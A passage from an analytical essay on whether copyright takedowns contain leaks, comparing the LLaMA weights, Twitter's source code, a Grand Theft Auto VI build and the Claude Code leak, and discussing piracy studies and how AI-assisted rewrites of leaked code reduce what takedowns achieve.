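In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models whose weights it offered to approved researchers for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights, roughly 220 gigabytes, on the message board 4chan. Meta asked sites to remove copies. Later in March it sent GitHub a takedown notice against a project that contained a script for downloading the weights but not the weights themselves.

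No reliable count exists of the leaked LLaMA copies, because they spread by torrent. Anyone with some technical skill could still get the weights, so Meta's takedown requests neither kept them secret nor delayed their spread much. Developers had LLaMA running on ordinary laptops within two weeks of the leak.

Meta was more successful at limiting open commercial use. The researchers who made Vicuna, a popular chatbot based on LLaMA, at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get the originals separately. Other researchers trained a substitute, OpenLLaMA, from scratch and licensed it for commercial use. That expense would have made little sense if companies had felt free to use the leaked weights. In July, Meta released Llama 2 under a license that allowed most companies to use it commercially.

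Meta's license and the risk of a lawsuit probably did more to restrain companies than the takedowns did. It was doubtful that copyright covered the weights, because no person had written them. But a company with investors and customers has more to lose from a dispute than a hobbyist does.

A GitHub user called FreeSpeechEnthusiast posted parts of Twitter's source code, apparently months before Twitter sent GitHub a takedown notice on March 24, 2023. GitHub removed the repository the same day. Twitter also asked a federal court in California for a subpoena requiring GitHub to identify the person who had posted the code and anyone who had downloaded it. The DMCA lets a copyright owner request such a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit.

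Only one repository is publicly known to have held Twitter's code, and no copy is known to have circulated widely afterward. This is the only one of the four cases in which a takedown seems to have made the material hard to find. The takedown may not have made the code secret again, because someone could have downloaded it during the months it was public and kept quiet.

How many people have seen a leak matters more than how long it has been online. Twitter acted months after its code leaked, but succeeded mainly because few people had noticed it. Anthropic acted within a day, but millions of people had already viewed its leak.

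### Take-Two and *Grand Theft Auto VI*

*Grand Theft Auto VI* went on sale for two game consoles on November 19, 2026. The same day, a hacking group called Cyberleek released what it said was a nearly complete Xbox version of the game. The leaked version is about 200 gigabytes, according to *Cyberleek drops what they claim is a near-complete GTA 6 Xbox build* (Park, 2026).

The group distributed the files by torrent but held back the program needed to start the game. According to Gamereactor's *Cyberleak's leaked GTA 6 build runs into a wall* (2026), the group promised to release that program on November 23, or earlier if its cryptocurrency token reached a market value of $15 million.

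A project called Leonida appeared on GitHub on November 21. Its developers wanted to convert the Xbox version of GTA 6 to run on PCs, and asked users to supply the game files themselves. The publisher, Take-Two, called this "intentionally misleading" because the only files users could realistically supply were the leaked ones, as Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026) reports. By November 24, GitHub had disabled Leonida's network of 3,007 repositories. Leonida's Discord server, which reportedly had almost 180,000 members, also disappeared, according to Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down*.

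Other projects continued. Some were already showing scenes from the game, though at low frame rates, according to Stegmüller's *GTA 6 für PC*. On December 1 Take-Two sent GitHub 11 more notices, ten of them against PC ports. The notices affected more than 7,855 repositories, according to GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC "commercial release" mentioned by Take-Two*. Two further notices, published on December 3, covered networks of 242 and 132 repositories, bringing the known total to more than 11,200 repositories in about ten days.

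Most of these repositories were forks, and the projects didn't include the game. Even if GitHub had removed every repository, the torrent would have remained. Take-Two's notices therefore couldn't restore secrecy, but they could make it harder for people to find a working port and for developers to cooperate on one.

Take-Two's December 1 takedown notices partly succeeded. WinFuture's *Fast 8000 GitHub-Repos weg* (2026) lists several projects that were still on GitHub afterward, but says many developers had stopped mentioning the game by name. That helps them avoid Take-Two's lawyers but also makes their work harder for ordinary players to find.

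Take-Two may mainly want to delay the unofficial PC ports until an official version is out. In its notices, it objects to a working PC version "prior to Take-Two's commercial release", and WinFuture mentions rumors of an official version within six to twelve months. If the unofficial ports remain slow and unstable until then, most players may wait and buy the game. No port was fully stable in early December, but that could be due more to the difficulty of the work than to the takedowns.

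Some of the notices also had doubtful targets. One was a general program for running Xbox games on Windows, which drew Take-Two's attention because of a *Grand Theft Auto VI* screenshot. Another was a remake of a small arcade game that players can find inside the main game. Developers on one project in the December 3 notices said they had not confirmed that the full game would start, according to GeekRadar's *GTA VI’s new copyright notices mention a PC release* (2026).

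Take-Two had also accused the developers of bypassing copy protection. GitHub found too little information to confirm this, but disabled the projects on other copyright grounds. Two weeks earlier, Take-Two had sent four notices against unofficial versions of the previous game, *Grand Theft Auto V*. Van der Sar points out in *Take-Two Targets Hundreds of GTA V Mobile Ports on GitHub* that Take-Two accused only one of the targeted repositories of hosting an infringing copy of the game.

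A removal may not last if the developers contest it. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* reports that GitHub restored an older fan project because Take-Two hadn't sued. Two reverse-engineered versions of earlier *Grand Theft Auto* games also came back after a counter notice, but went offline again months later when Take-Two sued their developers. An owner who wants to keep contested code offline may therefore have to sue.

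| Leak | Time before the takedown effort | Known copies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACS key, 2007 | About two months | Nearly 300,000 search results | The key stayed public, and hackers soon found its replacement |
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Days to weeks | Unknown, because they spread by torrent | The weights stayed available, but many developers avoided open commercial use |
| Twitter's source code, 2023 | Apparently months | One repository | GitHub removed it, and no copy is known to have spread widely |
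| *Grand Theft Auto VI*, 2026 | About four days | More than 11,200 repositories, mostly forks of ports without the game files | Some ports stayed online, and the game itself had spread by torrent |

The numbers of copies aren't comparable, since a search result may be only a news story about the AACS key.

### Whether takedowns reduce use

The best measurements of a takedown's effect come from film piracy. In January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, a large file-hosting site. The economists Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries before and after the shutdown. Revenue rose more in countries where Megaupload had been more popular. They estimated that the shutdown raised two film studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over the next 18 weeks.

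Danaher, Smith and two colleagues later studied court orders that required British internet providers to block piracy sites. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, users moved to other piracy sites or found ways around the block, and their use of legal services didn't increase. Use of paid streaming services increased when the providers blocked 19 major sites in 2013.

These studies show that making copies harder to find can change what ordinary people do, even if determined users still get them. They also suggest that removing one prominent source does little when a good substitute is easy to find.

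A developer whose copy of Claude Code had disappeared could go to claw-code, which was easier to find than the original leak and seemed legally safer. The takedown was therefore more like the blocking of The Pirate Bay than the later orders against 19 sites.

Anthropic also had less to gain from takedowns than a film studio does. Someone who can't find a pirated film may rent it instead, but people who ran a copy of Claude Code with Claude still paid Anthropic. Most people who opened the leaked files apparently wanted to see how the program worked, and they had no legal way to buy the source.

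The studies also concern whole websites. People who watch films differ from programmers, who usually know how to find a file elsewhere. A study of leaked code would have to compare downloads before and after a takedown with downloads of a similar leak that the owner left alone. GitHub could provide some of those numbers.

### Whether takedowns draw attention to a leak

People often call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand's lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house, which made the photograph famous. The AACS key is probably the best example in software. Search results for it increased about thirtyfold overnight, right after Digg began deleting posts, and many people published the key purely in protest.

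But the attention the key got doesn't measure how much people used it. Most people who posted the key probably never copied a disc with it. Google's result counts are rough estimates and include pages that only reported the controversy.

In Claude Code's case, most of the attention came before the takedown was widely known. Chaofan Shou's post had already spread widely, and claw-code had announced its 50,000th star. The takedown led to another round of news stories on April 1, but these were largely about lawful forks. If Anthropic had sent an accurate notice against 97 repositories, journalists would have had much less to write about.

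Twitter's takedown probably drew attention to its leak. Many people first heard of the code when the press reported the court filing, but by then the only known copy was gone. Publicity does much less harm when it comes after the removal and nobody has a copy to share.

The effect of the *Grand Theft Auto VI* takedown is hard to separate from other causes. GitHub disabled more than twice as many repositories on December 1 as it had a week earlier. Some developers may have started or copied projects in response to the first notice. But Cyberleek had also promised the missing program for November 23, the day before GitHub published that notice, and the game was one of the most anticipated releases in years.

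A takedown therefore draws the most attention to a leak when the leak is small enough to repost in seconds, when people see the removal as censorship, and when they hadn't already heard of the leak. People had clearly already heard of the Claude Code leak. A takedown may still be worthwhile for a famous leak, because it puts companies on notice and leaves fewer copies for casual searchers to find. But the owner should keep the request as narrow as possible, since wrongly targeting innocent users can turn a routine removal into news.

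### What AI rewriting changes

Before AI agents, an owner who removed every copy of a leaked program would also have removed most of its practical value. Someone with a private copy could write a new program with the same functions, but this took a lot of work. The rewrite in *Altai* took about six months, whereas Sigrid Jin's agents had a working tool within a day.

The survival model counts only copies of the original files, so even if all 97 disappeared, people could still use a rewrite that does the same thing. Someone making a rewrite needs the original only once. An agent can read a private copy months after the takedown and produce a program that shares no text with it, so automated searches for matching files would not find the new program.

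According to WinFuture, modders used AI coding tools, including Claude Code, on *Grand Theft Auto VI*. IBTimes UK's *GTA 6 Pirates Turn to AI* (2026) reports that they had the game running on Windows within hours of getting the missing program. Two days before the program's promised release, Gamereactor had called the lack of a working Xbox emulator a technical wall.

Rewriting makes little difference to secrecy, which one private copy already defeats. Of the four aims, it matters most for open commercial use. Companies that wanted a legally safer substitute for LLaMA had to wait for someone to pay to train a new model, but rewriting a coding tool costs far less. A company that would never use leaked files might use a rewrite, and stopping it would be much harder for the owner than stopping the use of an exact copy.

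It also shortens the time in which a takedown can help. Jin's repository switched from the leaked code to the Python version about six hours after Shou's post. A notice sent that morning might have removed some copies that other developers could have used, but it wouldn't have stopped Jin, who already had the files.

A rewrite starts to fall behind as soon as the original program changes, so somebody has to maintain it. Michels and colleagues suggest that AI increases productivity on new code, but that the gains shrink or even reverse on mature projects. This is still a conjecture, but it is consistent with what happened to claw-code, whose maintainers had stopped recommending it by June.

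AI also can't easily replace material whose value lies in its exact content. The *Grand Theft Auto VI* ports still needed the leaked game's art, sound and maps, because a new program that behaves like the original doesn't contain them. Claude Code has hardly any such material, since its value lies mostly in what it does, which another program can do too.
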